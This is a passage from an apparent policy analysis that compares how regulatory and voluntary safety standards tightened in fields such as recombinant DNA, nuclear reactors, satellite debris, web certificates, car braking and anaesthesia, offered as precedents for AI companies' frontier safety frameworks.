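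Most of these limits could also be changed under existing powers. The ozone treaty's parties could tighten its limits through adjustments, EPA could use the Clean Air Act to limit lead, and OSHA had emergency powers that let it act within weeks. None of them first had to establish that the subject should be regulated. Only the car standards required a new act of Congress.

These limits tightened quickly once the process began, but a great deal of harm had usually accumulated by then. Refiners had sold leaded petrol for about sixty years before the cut of 1985, and the Louisville workers had breathed vinyl chloride for years before anyone connected it with their illness. The ozone case comes closest to action in advance. When governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was thirteen years old, scientists still disputed the cause of the Antarctic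 hole, and the extra skin cancers were only projected.

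## Have rules tightened against accidents that had not yet happened?

The ozone negotiators could point to measurements of a hole, but a sudden accident can't be measured before it happens. Anyone who wants a stricter rule beforehand has to argue from theory, small experiments or incidents that could have gone worse. Frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with risks of this kind. American authorities have tightened rules against such accidents without waiting for a catastrophe in at least three fields: gene splicing and nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and dead satellites in 2022. How long the rules lasted has varied widely.

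### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The plan included putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and a microbiologist named Robert Pollack telephoned to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how Berg sounded out other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. (Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health, NIH, when it issued the rules that followed, so he is a well-informed witness but not a neutral one.)

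Within two years the technique had become easy, because a newly isolated enzyme cut DNA so that pieces from different sources would stick together. In June 1973 scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other cells. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

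About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume the halted research. They disagreed a good deal. James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was alone in his group in insisting on stricter rules for animal viruses. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that scientists might face, and one said the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning, they approved a provisional statement with only four or five hands raised against it.

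The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched precautions to the estimated danger of each type of experiment and advised against a few experiments altogether. NIH's advisory committee had already adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories when it met on 28 February, the day after the conference.

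The full NIH guidelines of June 1976 were stricter and much more detailed. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary, well-run laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. P3 required safety cabinets and air pressure that kept germs in. A separate scale, from EK1 to EK3, rated how poorly the host bacterium would survive if it escaped. EK2 required that no more than one cell in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. Cloning random pieces of monkey or human DNA required either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. NIH also prohibited six kinds of experiment, including the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

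The field went from having no special rules in early 1974 to having detailed ones by the middle of 1976, without any accident in between. The nearest thing to an earlier incident was the discovery, around 1960, that some polio vaccine contained SV40. Several million people had received the contaminated vaccine, but by 1973 their cancer rates showed no sign of change. The contamination was arguably a near miss, and it explains why SV40 made people nervous. But the main fear, that an engineered germ would escape and spread, was purely a forecast.

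NIH could move quickly because it funded the research. It had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it could withdraw grants without a new law. Companies that took no federal money were outside its reach and complied voluntarily. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take the history of these guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Scientists do seem to have written the rules, but the threat of losing funding must have encouraged compliance.

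Complying with the rules mainly took time and laboratory space. P3 rooms were scarce, and the United States had very few P4 facilities. In 1977 a team in San Francisco destroyed its clones of the rat insulin gene and started again because it had used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The following year a Harvard group took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England.

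### Why NIH relaxed the rules

According to Fredrickson, nobody substantively relaxed the Asilomar agreements until the end of 1978. The revised NIH guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted about a third of experiments and lowered the required containment for most others. Over the next two years, NIH removed nearly all the special requirements for routine work with K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In 1982, it replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review. Two scientists had proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but the advisory committee kept them compulsory for grant holders.

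There was evidence of safety by then. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and did badly in the human gut. The same year biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA would usually fail to make the animal protein. NIH also tested the risk directly. Its scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 in a P4 laboratory and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus.

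There was also a lot of pressure to relax the rules. Congress considered about a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977, and scientists lobbied hard against them, partly by arguing that the hazards had been exaggerated. Companies had begun to form around the technique, and American researchers complained that foreign rivals worked under looser rules. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the Falmouth meeting had answered only whether E. coli K-12 could cause an epidemic, and that policymakers wrongly took this to settle broader questions, such as the risk to laboratory workers.

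Evidence and pressure both seem to be needed to explain the relaxation. The evidence on K-12 came first and would probably have justified much of the relaxation without any lobbying. Pressure better explains how far and how fast NIH applied the K-12 findings to other organisms. But NIH kept stricter requirements where the evidence was weakest, such as for genes that make potent toxins, which counts against the view that it simply gave in.

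### American reactors before Three Mile Island

Reactor regulators had far more power than NIH, because nobody could build or run a commercial reactor without a federal licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued the licences until January 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. From late 1970, agency staff published guides that described the designs and methods they would accept. A guide was not law, but a utility that did not follow one had to persuade the staff that its own approach was as safe. There were 21 guides for power reactors at the end of 1971 and 143 at the end of 1978.

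A count like this is a crude measure, since some guides may require major changes to a plant while others only record what engineers already do. The rules on emergency cooling show more clearly how standards tightened. Reactor fuel stays hot after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks, pumps must quickly flood the core with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped before it reached the model core. No full-size reactor had ever had such an accident, but the AEC issued interim requirements in June 1971, held hearings that lasted more than a year, and adopted final requirements at the end of 1973. The final requirements lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. More importantly, they made utilities use pessimistic assumptions when calculating whether a plant would stay below that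 limit.

Regulators tightened nuclear standards in response to forecast risks, but pressure from opponents of nuclear power also contributed. Citizens' groups used licensing hearings to demand stricter standards, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to review each plant's environmental effects far more thoroughly.

Construction costs show how heavy the requirements became, though inflation accounts for some of the increase. NRRI (1980), a research institute that served state utility regulators, reported that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by nearly 18% a year over the previous decade, or about fivefold in total, which appears to include general inflation. In a 1981 study, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff removed inflation and interest and found that the cost per kilowatt rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, slightly less than doubling every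 five years. The cost of coal plants rose by 68%. Multinational Monitor (1986) gives the same comparison as a ratio, reporting that nuclear plants cost little more to build than coal plants at the start of the 1970s and over one and a half times as much at the end, even though coal plants had added expensive pollution controls.

The physicist Bernard Cohen, in a chapter that circulates as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), blamed the end of nuclear construction on escalating costs rather than fear of accidents. By his figures, a plant of a given output needed 41% more steel, 27% more concrete, 50% more piping and 36% more electrical cable in the late 1970s than in the early 1970s. Costs rose much more than these quantities did, so most of the extra money must have gone on labour, delay, stricter specifications and redesign during construction.

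Regulation was only one cause of the rising costs. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, reports that the AEC itself listed changes in regulatory procedures among several reasons for the rapid escalation. Komanoff (1985) also faulted the industry and the government for years of cost estimates that treated hopes as facts. The increase in cost per kilowatt is therefore an upper bound on how much the rules tightened, and probably a loose one.

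One serious incident did occur during the decade. On 22 March 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, used a candle to look for air leaks around some cables and set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and knocked out the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Operators improvised with other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water. No radiation escaped and nobody was seriously injured, so this was a near miss rather than a disaster. NRC staff issued new guidance on fire protection in 1976, but the agency did not issue a binding rule until 1980, after Three Mile Island. The staff had already issued around ninety of the 143 guides by the end of 1974, so the fire cannot explain that tightening.

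### Did the reactor rules buy safety?

Cohen thought the added rules achieved very little. He considered the plants of the early 1970s safe enough already, and argued that making reactors unaffordable led utilities to burn more coal, which killed people through air pollution. Komanoff explained the regulators' actions more sympathetically. The number of American power reactors roughly tripled between 1971 and 1978, so each one had to be about three times as safe to keep the expected number of accidents per year the same. On this account, much of the tightening only held the total risk steady.

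Estimates of accident risk were too uncertain to settle the question. A large federal study in 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used actual incidents from 1969 to 1979, including Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, and estimated the chance at between one in 600 and one in 200, at least 30 times higher.

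The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 suggests that regulators had spent a decade tightening rules against a different accident from the one that happened. A valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building, an older requirement, kept nearly all the radiation in. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the NRC had focused on equipment and large pipe breaks, and had paid too little attention to operators and smaller failures.

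The NRC kept these rules and added many more after 1979, although in 1985 it adopted a rule that made its staff justify the cost of most new requirements for existing plants. But the business of building plants did not last. Cohen points out that no American plant ordered after 1974 would ever be finished. OTA, which advised Congress on technology, wrote in 1984 that no electric utility would seriously consider nuclear power, and gave the example of a reactor in Washington State that its owners had shelved at 60% complete after spending $2.1 billion. Komanoff thought the losses on plants still unfinished after 1982 might reach $100 billion. For some years utilities had resisted new requirements less because they expected to recover such costs from their customers, but by the 1980s state regulators were refusing to let them pass on the full amount.

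### Dead satellites

A satellite in low orbit moves at more than seven kilometres a second, so a dead one that hits another object can produce thousands of fragments, each of which may destroy something else. In the 1990s NASA proposed that operators ensure their satellites leave low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, within 25 years of finishing their work. Other space agencies adopted the guideline. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American commercial satellites, used it as a benchmark for applications.

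On 29 September 2022 the FCC cut the 25-year benchmark to five years and made it a binding rule. This fivefold tightening came four years after the FCC first requested comments in 2018, and more than twenty years after NASA's original proposal.

The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022) justifies the change mainly by the growth in the number of satellites. More than 4,800 were operating at the end of 2021, many of them launched in the previous two years, and companies planned tens of thousands more. Commissioner Nathan Simington conceded that debris was "a problem, but not a crisis. Not yet." He supported the rule because he thought the worst time to write it would be during a crisis.

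NASA's modelling showed that a five-year limit would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years, which NASA described as "not a statistically significant benefit". The FCC's commissioners were more persuaded by Darren McKnight, a debris specialist at the tracking company LeoLabs, who replied that NASA had modelled the wrong thing. He argued that by counting what would accumulate over two centuries, NASA had ignored debris at lower altitudes that falls out of orbit within decades but can destroy a working satellite before it does. He calculated that a dead satellite makes 135,000 uncontrolled orbits in 25 years and crosses the paths of 800 active spacecraft.

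The FCC's five-year limit is best classed as a rule against forecast harm, although it followed a costly collision that hurt nobody. On 10 February 2009 a working communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, about 790 kilometres above Siberia, and the wreckage included around 2,000 pieces large enough to track. The new rule is meant to prevent this sort of accident. Cosmos 2251 had been dead for some 14 years, so a 25-year limit would have allowed it to be there but a five-year limit would not. The US military responded sooner, by starting to screen all working satellites for close approaches. The FCC acted 13 years after the collision, in 2022, when every specialist knew about it. But the FCC mentioned past collisions only in a footnote when explaining why 25 years was too long, so by the test of stated reasons the collision was not the trigger.

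The five-year limit was also fairly cheap for the companies. SpaceX, Boeing and Iridium all supported it, and SpaceX told the FCC that 25 years was much longer than most current missions needed. Operators have to carry extra fuel or fly lower, but they also spend less on avoiding other operators' dead satellites. This fits Karnofsky's observation that governments find it easiest to require what companies already do. The FCC exempted satellites already in orbit, and those authorized but not yet launched had until 29 September 2024 to comply. The limit was a bigger burden for small research satellites without engines, and the FCC said it would consider waivers for them.

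Some in Congress questioned the decision. The FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, wrote to members of the House science committee that the agency's power over radio licences had covered debris for more than twenty years (FCC, 2022). That power applies to foreign satellites whose operators want to serve American customers, but not to satellites that belong to the US government.

The five-year limit has survived a change of administration. The White House budget office approved the related paperwork in July 2024, which allowed the FCC to bring the rule fully into effect (Federal Register, 2024). In July 2026 a commission with new leadership voted to replace its entire satellite rulebook. In a statement released with the decision, a commissioner boasted of "scrapping our rules in their entirety" but counted orbital debris among the agency's core responsibilities (FCC, 2026). The FCC's *Space Modernization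 for the 21st Century* (2026) keeps the five-year limit and adds some duties, such as sharing data on each satellite's position. The commission kept the limit even though it was interested in deregulation, and two months later it exempted space activities from certain environmental regulations, as Jewett (2026) reports in *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*.

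The 2026 version adds an exception, applying the five-year deadline "barring catastrophic failure of satellite components". In 2022 the FCC had refused a general exception for failures and told operators to ask for waivers, which it said it would not grant liberally. Satellites that break down are the ones most likely to stay in orbit, so the change could matter a lot if the FCC interprets "catastrophic" broadly. Nobody will know for some time, because the rule applies only to satellites launched after September 2024, and none can miss the deadline before the autumn of 2029.

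The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, proposed a similar rule setting a deadline for disposing of rockets' upper stages. It withdrew the proposal and will continue to deal with debris licence by licence, according to SpaceNexus' *Space Debris Regulations*, a commercial guide.

### Do precautionary rules last?

After refiners removed lead from petrol, doctors could see lead levels in children's blood fall. A rule against an accident that never happens produces no such evidence of success. Ten years without an accident could mean that the rule worked or that nobody ever needed it, while the people who must obey it notice the burden every year. One would therefore expect such rules to weaken over time, and the gene-splicing rules did.

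The reactor rules, however, kept growing before 1979 without a large accident to justify them. The difference may be partly that reactor risks were harder to test. Biologists could give altered bacteria to mice and learn within weeks whether the animals fell ill. Engineers could test pipes and pumps, but they could not run a thousand reactors for twenty years to see how often one melted down. Critics of the NRC therefore could not show by experiment that a requirement was unnecessary, and every unusual incident gave the staff a reason to add another.

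Who bore the burden of the rules also mattered. The biologists bore the burden of their own rules while competing with laboratories abroad. Utilities could for a long time pass their costs on to customers. A satellite operator pays to remove its own satellites but gains when its rivals have to remove theirs, so the companies have a reason to defend the limit.

Rules on dangerous research have continued to alternate between tighter and looser. In October 2014, after several harmless accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017, and in 2025 another administration ordered a new halt.

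Relaxing a rule does not necessarily mean the rule failed. If NIH had kept human insulin genes in P4 laboratories after the evidence came in, it would have delayed useful medicine with very little gain in safety. NIH also kept its oversight system in place. When its advisory committee held its forty-second meeting in February 1990, it still used the 1976 definition of recombinant DNA, and its agenda included an experiment that would put an altered gene into human patients.

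## How fast have voluntary industry standards tightened?

NIH could withhold grants and the FCC could refuse licences. Nobody with that kind of power enforces AI companies' frameworks, so the closest match in other industries is the voluntary standard. The consequences of ignoring a voluntary standard vary widely. If a company sells website certificates that last longer than the industry's limit, browsers will refuse them. An American chemical company that neglected its trade association's safety code in the 1990s could expect few consequences.

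### Website certificates

A website's security certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. Until a certificate expires, a thief who has copied the site's secret key, or a previous owner of the address, may be able to impersonate the site. Issuers can cancel a certificate early, but browsers don't reliably check for cancellations. The maximum lifetime of a certificate is therefore a numerical safety limit, like the limit on lead in petrol.

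Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on the maximum lifetime of website security certificates through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body they formed in 2006. Its first common rules, released in December 2011 and effective the following July, limited lifetimes to 60 months and scheduled a later cut to 39 months (CA/Browser Forum, 2011).

| In force from | Maximum lifetime | Tightening factor since the previous limit |
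|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months | |
| April 2015 | 39 months | 1.5 in under three years |
| March 2018 | 825 days | 1.4 in three years |
| September 2020 | 398 days | 2.1 in two and a half years |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 2.0 in five and a half years |
| March 2027 (due) | 100 days | 2.0 in one year |
| March 2029 (due) | 47 days | 2.1 in two years |

The limit fell by only about a third in the first five years. It then fell by about two-thirds in two and a half years, from 39 months in February 2018 to 398 days in September 2020.

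The Forum's voting rules explain the slow start. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the certificate issuers that vote and a majority of the browser makers, so the issuers can block it. In February 2017, issuers rejected a limit of about thirteen months by 24 votes to 1, and the browser makers split evenly (Hall, 2017, *Voting results on Ballot 185*). Three weeks later, nobody voted against a looser limit of 825 days (CA/Browser Forum, 2017, *Ballot 193*).

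Google tried again in 2019 to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime, proposing a limit of 398 days. One of its arguments, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), was that an issuer could reuse an old identity check for 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825, so a mistake could persist for four and a half years. All seven browser members voted yes, but the issuers voted no by 20 to 11.

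The issuers spoke for customers who would have to do the extra work. In *Ballot SC22*, Entrust's Chris Bailey (2019) complained that the security problems were hypothetical and that nobody had given a comprehensive analysis of the benefits. He also cited a poll by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81% of the customers who responded opposed the change and 70% said they used no automation to replace certificates.

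Apple then imposed the limit on its own. Its notice of 3 March 2020, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Wilson, 2020), limited certificates issued from 1 September to 398 days. Issuers could still sell longer ones, but hardly any website owner would buy a certificate that did not work on iPhones. Google followed in June. According to its *Certificate Lifetimes*, Chrome would reject certificates that lasted too long and might stop trusting the company that had issued them, which would put most issuers out of business.

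By July 2020, a 398-day limit on certificate lifespans was likely to take effect however the CA/Browser Forum voted. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) reports that every issuer in its programme already planned to comply, and that Mozilla intended to pursue the change through its own policy if the Forum voted no. The Forum passed *Ballot SC031* (2020), which wrote the browser makers' separate requirements into the common rules. Issuers supported it by 15 to 4, ten months after they had defeated the same limit. When GoDaddy issued some certificates that exceeded the limit, Google's Ryan Sleevi logged the breach in Mozilla's public tracker (*GoDaddy*).

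One browser maker can do this because a website has to work in all the popular browsers, so the strictest browser's policy becomes the effective rule for everyone.

Issuers resisted much less in 2025. Apple proposed the schedule that ends at 47 days, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. HARICA, a Greek issuer, had argued in the debate under Wilson (2025), *Discussion Period Begins*, that 100 days was short enough. It expected the number of certificates to double at each step, to eight times the current volume, and doubted that enough website addresses changed hands to justify the increase. It still voted yes, perhaps because the debate persuaded it or because of what happened in 2020. The dates in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* match the figures above, and DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate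 Validity* confirms that the 200-day limit began on 15 March 2026. The last two steps are only scheduled, and the ballot deliberately leaves room to change them.

Shorter lifetimes had also become easier to manage. The nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt has long given away 90-day certificates, with software that renews them automatically. A shorter limit adds little work for sites that use such software, but staff who install certificates by hand will have to do so about eight times as often by 2029.

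### Was there a disaster behind the certificate rules?

A serious breach occurred in 2011, just before the first common rules for certificate issuers. An intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created at least 531 false certificates, according to *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). Someone then used one of them, for Google's sites, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, which may have exposed their emails and passwords. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

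The breach probably sped up the Forum's rules rather than prompting them. The Forum published them less than three months later, and The Register's *Security mandates aim to shore up shattered SSL system* (2011) presented them as a response to breaches of this kind, but the Forum described them as the product of several years' work. A 2011 draft of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011), already numbered 30b, still lists DigiNotar as a member. The breach had a clearer effect on the separate network security rules of August 2012, which GlobalSign's *CA Network Security Practices* describes as a response to the 2011 attacks.

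The 2019 and 2025 ballots on further cuts in certificate lifetime cite research on certificates that outlive a change of ownership, and repeated errors by issuers. Neither mentions DigiNotar. Mozilla also cites the replacement of two outdated methods of signing certificates, which took five years and three years because the old certificates lasted that long, leaving users exposed in the meantime. These reasons are mostly forecasts of harm, with some small, countable failures. The tightening from 39 months to 398 days therefore counts as fast and, judging by the stated reasons, had no triggering disaster.

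This tightening was also easy because browser makers could enforce it by changing a number in their software, and most of the burden fell on other people.

### The braking pledge

Carmakers had more say over the rules for automatic emergency braking, a system that detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, twenty companies that sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States promised to make it standard on 95% of their light vehicles by the year that began on 1 September 2022. The federal car safety regulator, NHTSA, brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. NHTSA expected the pledge to bring in the technology about three years sooner than a formal rule would have.

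IIHS announced in December 2023 that the carmakers had fulfilled the pledge for light vehicles. Heavier pickup trucks had until 2025. Ten carmakers had reached 95% by the summer of 2020, when General Motors was still below 50%. The deadline year began six and a half years after the promise, so the industry as a whole narrowly missed the five-year test, although half of the companies met it.

No single crash prompted the carmakers' pledge. Rear-end collisions are common, insurers pay for them, and IIHS researchers had found that warning and braking systems together cut them by about half. The carmakers also had reason to expect a mandatory rule if they did nothing, because safety advocates, including former NHTSA head Joan Claybrook, had petitioned for one in January 2016.

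The twenty companies agreed to a modest standard. Braking systems were tested at 12 and 25 miles an hour, and one qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in either test or by 5 in both. It didn't have to stop the car or recognize a pedestrian. NHTSA turned down the advocates' petition a year later because it preferred the steps it had already taken. A common worry about voluntary rules is that a weak one will take the place of a strong one, and for some years that happened here.

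Congress ordered a binding rule in the infrastructure law of November 2021. NHTSA issued it in April 2024, and it requires far more than the pledge did. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

The carmakers' trade association called the requirements impractical with current technology and sued in January 2025, three days before the change of administration. As issued, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Ten years after the pledge, carmakers have still had to meet only their own standard.

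This case supports Hubinger's argument fairly well, since a weak first standard led to a much stronger one in eight years. By then nearly every new car had the hardware, so NHTSA could argue about how well the brakes should work rather than whether to fit them. But the stronger standard came from a legislature and is not yet secure.

### The small-overlap crash test

IIHS introduced its next frontal crash test without asking carmakers to agree to it. Since 1995 it had published results from a test in which 40% of a car's front hits a barrier, and by the late 2000s most models did well. Its researchers then looked at real crashes that had killed or badly hurt people in the front seats of highly rated cars. In about a quarter of them, only the outer edge of the front had hit something, such as a tree or pole. An impact there misses the main beams meant to crumple and can push the front wheel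 back into the driver's legs.

In the new test, announced in August 2012, a car hit a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only 25% of its width, on the driver's side. IIHS first tested eleven luxury and near-luxury cars. It rated two good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (a Mercedes, an Audi and two Lexus models). The engineering was not new, since Volvo, whose car did well, had been running similar tests since the late 1980s.

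IIHS publishes one-word ratings and gives models an award that carmakers like to advertise, but it can't ban a car. From the end of 2012, a model needed a rating of good or acceptable in the new test to win the top award.

Toyota's Camry, one of the best-selling cars in the country, was rated poor in December 2012. The magazine Consumer Reports withdrew its recommendation in October 2013 because of the result. Toyota altered the car's structure, and the Camry was rated acceptable within a few months. By the middle of 2016, after less than four years and with no law or promise requiring it, thirteen manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 models. Nearly three-quarters of those models were then rated good, but the rate for all cars would have been lower, since this figure covers only models that manufacturers had tried to fix.

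Some manufacturers had improved their cars' results in the driver-side crash test without protecting passengers equally well. In 2016 IIHS ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. Passengers faced the same kind of crash, but nobody had been publishing passenger-side results. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first thirteen cars earned a good rating.

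Safety seems to have improved, but by less than the improvement in ratings might suggest. IIHS later estimated that drivers of cars rated good were about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

Anaesthetists had fewer outsiders looking at their results, but they faced lawsuits. A patient under general anaesthesia often can't breathe without help. If a tube slips out or the oxygen runs low and nobody notices, brain damage can begin within minutes. In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, collected several hundred accounts of mishaps and near misses from anaesthetists and found human error in about four-fifths of them. In 1982 a national television programme reported that 6,000 Americans a year died or suffered brain damage from anaesthesia accidents.

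Injured patients sued, and juries could award large sums when a healthy person came out of a minor operation brain-damaged. At the insurer that covered Harvard's teaching hospitals, anaesthetists were about 3% of the doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of the payouts. The hospitals owned the insurer, so they bore the cost of the accidents.

A committee of Harvard anaesthetists reviewed the insurer's claims and concluded that better monitoring would have prevented many of the worst injuries. In 1985 the nine hospitals adopted minimum standards. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, monitor the heart's electrical activity continuously, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. The measures were ordinary, but no American medical body had set such detailed requirements for anaesthesia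 before, and some doctors disliked being told how to practise.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards for the whole country in October 1986. At first it only encouraged the use of pulse oximeters, which clip on to a finger and measure the oxygen in the blood, but from January 1990 it required them. In under five years, the profession stopped leaving monitoring to each doctor's judgment and began requiring a specific new device for every patient, which counts as a substantial new duty.

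The society had no inspectors, but malpractice law gave doctors a reason to comply. Courts ask whether a doctor met the accepted standard of care, and after 1986 a patient's lawyer could cite the society's written standard. Some insurers also gave discounts to anaesthetists who promised to follow it. New York and New Jersey had put similar requirements into state regulations by about the end of the 1980s.

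It is hard to say how many lives this saved. John Eichhorn, who had led the Harvard committee, published the best-known figures in 1989. He counted the severe accidents caused solely by anaesthesia among about a million relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. He found ten among 757,000 patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards.

The accident rate fell from one in about 76,000 to one in 244,000, but there were very few accidents in either period. The old rate would have produced about three accidents in the later period. Even if the standards had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would have occurred by chance about one time in five. Hospitals were also buying better equipment and improving training during the same years, and Eichhorn had no comparison group.

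The speed at which anaesthesia monitoring standards tightened is well documented, but larger studies did not settle whether monitoring made patients safer. In a Danish trial published in 1993, researchers randomly assigned more than 20,000 patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Doctors with the device spotted far more cases of low oxygen, but the two groups had about the same number of complications and deaths. The Institute of Medicine wrote in 1999 that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about two in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about one in 200,000 or fewer. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist, replied in 2002 that the lower figure relied on a narrow definition, and that in his own hospitals about one anaesthetic in 13,000 contributed to a death. Most anaesthetists are convinced that monitoring helps, and they are very probably right.

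Whether a disaster triggered the change again depends on how disaster is defined. Each patient's death was sudden and a catastrophe for a family, but the deaths occurred one at a time, and Harvard acted on claims that had accumulated since 1976 rather than on a single event. This is an unusual kind of slow harm, measured by insurance payments.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's code is the one most clearly linked to a disaster. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, part-owned by the American company Union Carbide, leaked a toxic gas that killed several thousand people. Public opinion of chemical companies, already low, got worse, and in 1986 Congress made factories report their toxic emissions each year. Canadian producers had been working on a statement of principles before the accident, and in 1985 they made it a condition of membership in their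 association. The American association adopted its own version in 1988, and both called the programme Responsible Care.

The programme was ambitious on paper. Every member had to accept a set of guiding principles and, over the next few years, six codes with about a hundred management practices, covering subjects such as pollution prevention, the safety of chemical processes and emergency planning with neighbours. But the codes mostly described how to manage a plant and did not limit how much it could emit. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. In the 1990s the programme required no outside checks, and the association does not seem to have expelled any member for falling short.

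In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results using the emissions reports that Congress had required. Their data covered about 3,600 chemical plants, inside and outside the programme, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each release by its toxicity, because a kilogram of one chemical can do much more harm than a kilogram of another. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. This let them compare members with non-members over time, even though members tended to be larger.

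Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. That alone would not be a failure, since improving the worst performers would achieve the most. But members then improved more slowly than non-members. Because emissions were falling across the industry in these years, an association could still truthfully report that its members were getting cleaner.

King and Lenox blamed the absence of penalties. The public could not easily tell one chemical company from another, so even members that had not done the work benefited from any goodwill the programme earned. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from membership, and without audits or expulsions they could join for the reputation and do the minimum.

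King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the scores missed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two papers published in 2013. They agreed with King and Lenox on pollution, estimating that toxicity-weighted emissions from members' plants were about 16% higher than those from comparable plants. But they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds.

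The second result deserves more attention because the programme followed an accident, not a scandal about routine emissions. An explosion can ruin the company that has it, so managers may have had their own reasons to take the safety codes seriously, while the harm from routine pollution falls mostly on other people. If so, a voluntary code without penalties can help companies do what is already in their interest, but is much less effective otherwise. From 2005 the American association required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems, effectively admitting that self-assessment had not been enough.

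### Who could punish the laggards?

| Standard | Who could punish a company or doctor that lagged | The penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate lifetimes | Browser makers | Certificates stop working, and the issuer may lose all trust |
| Braking pledge | Nobody directly | Embarrassment in published progress reports |
| Small-overlap test | IIHS, through buyers | A poor rating and no award |
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Courts and malpractice insurers | Lost lawsuits and higher premiums |
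| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The trade association | Expulsion, apparently never used |

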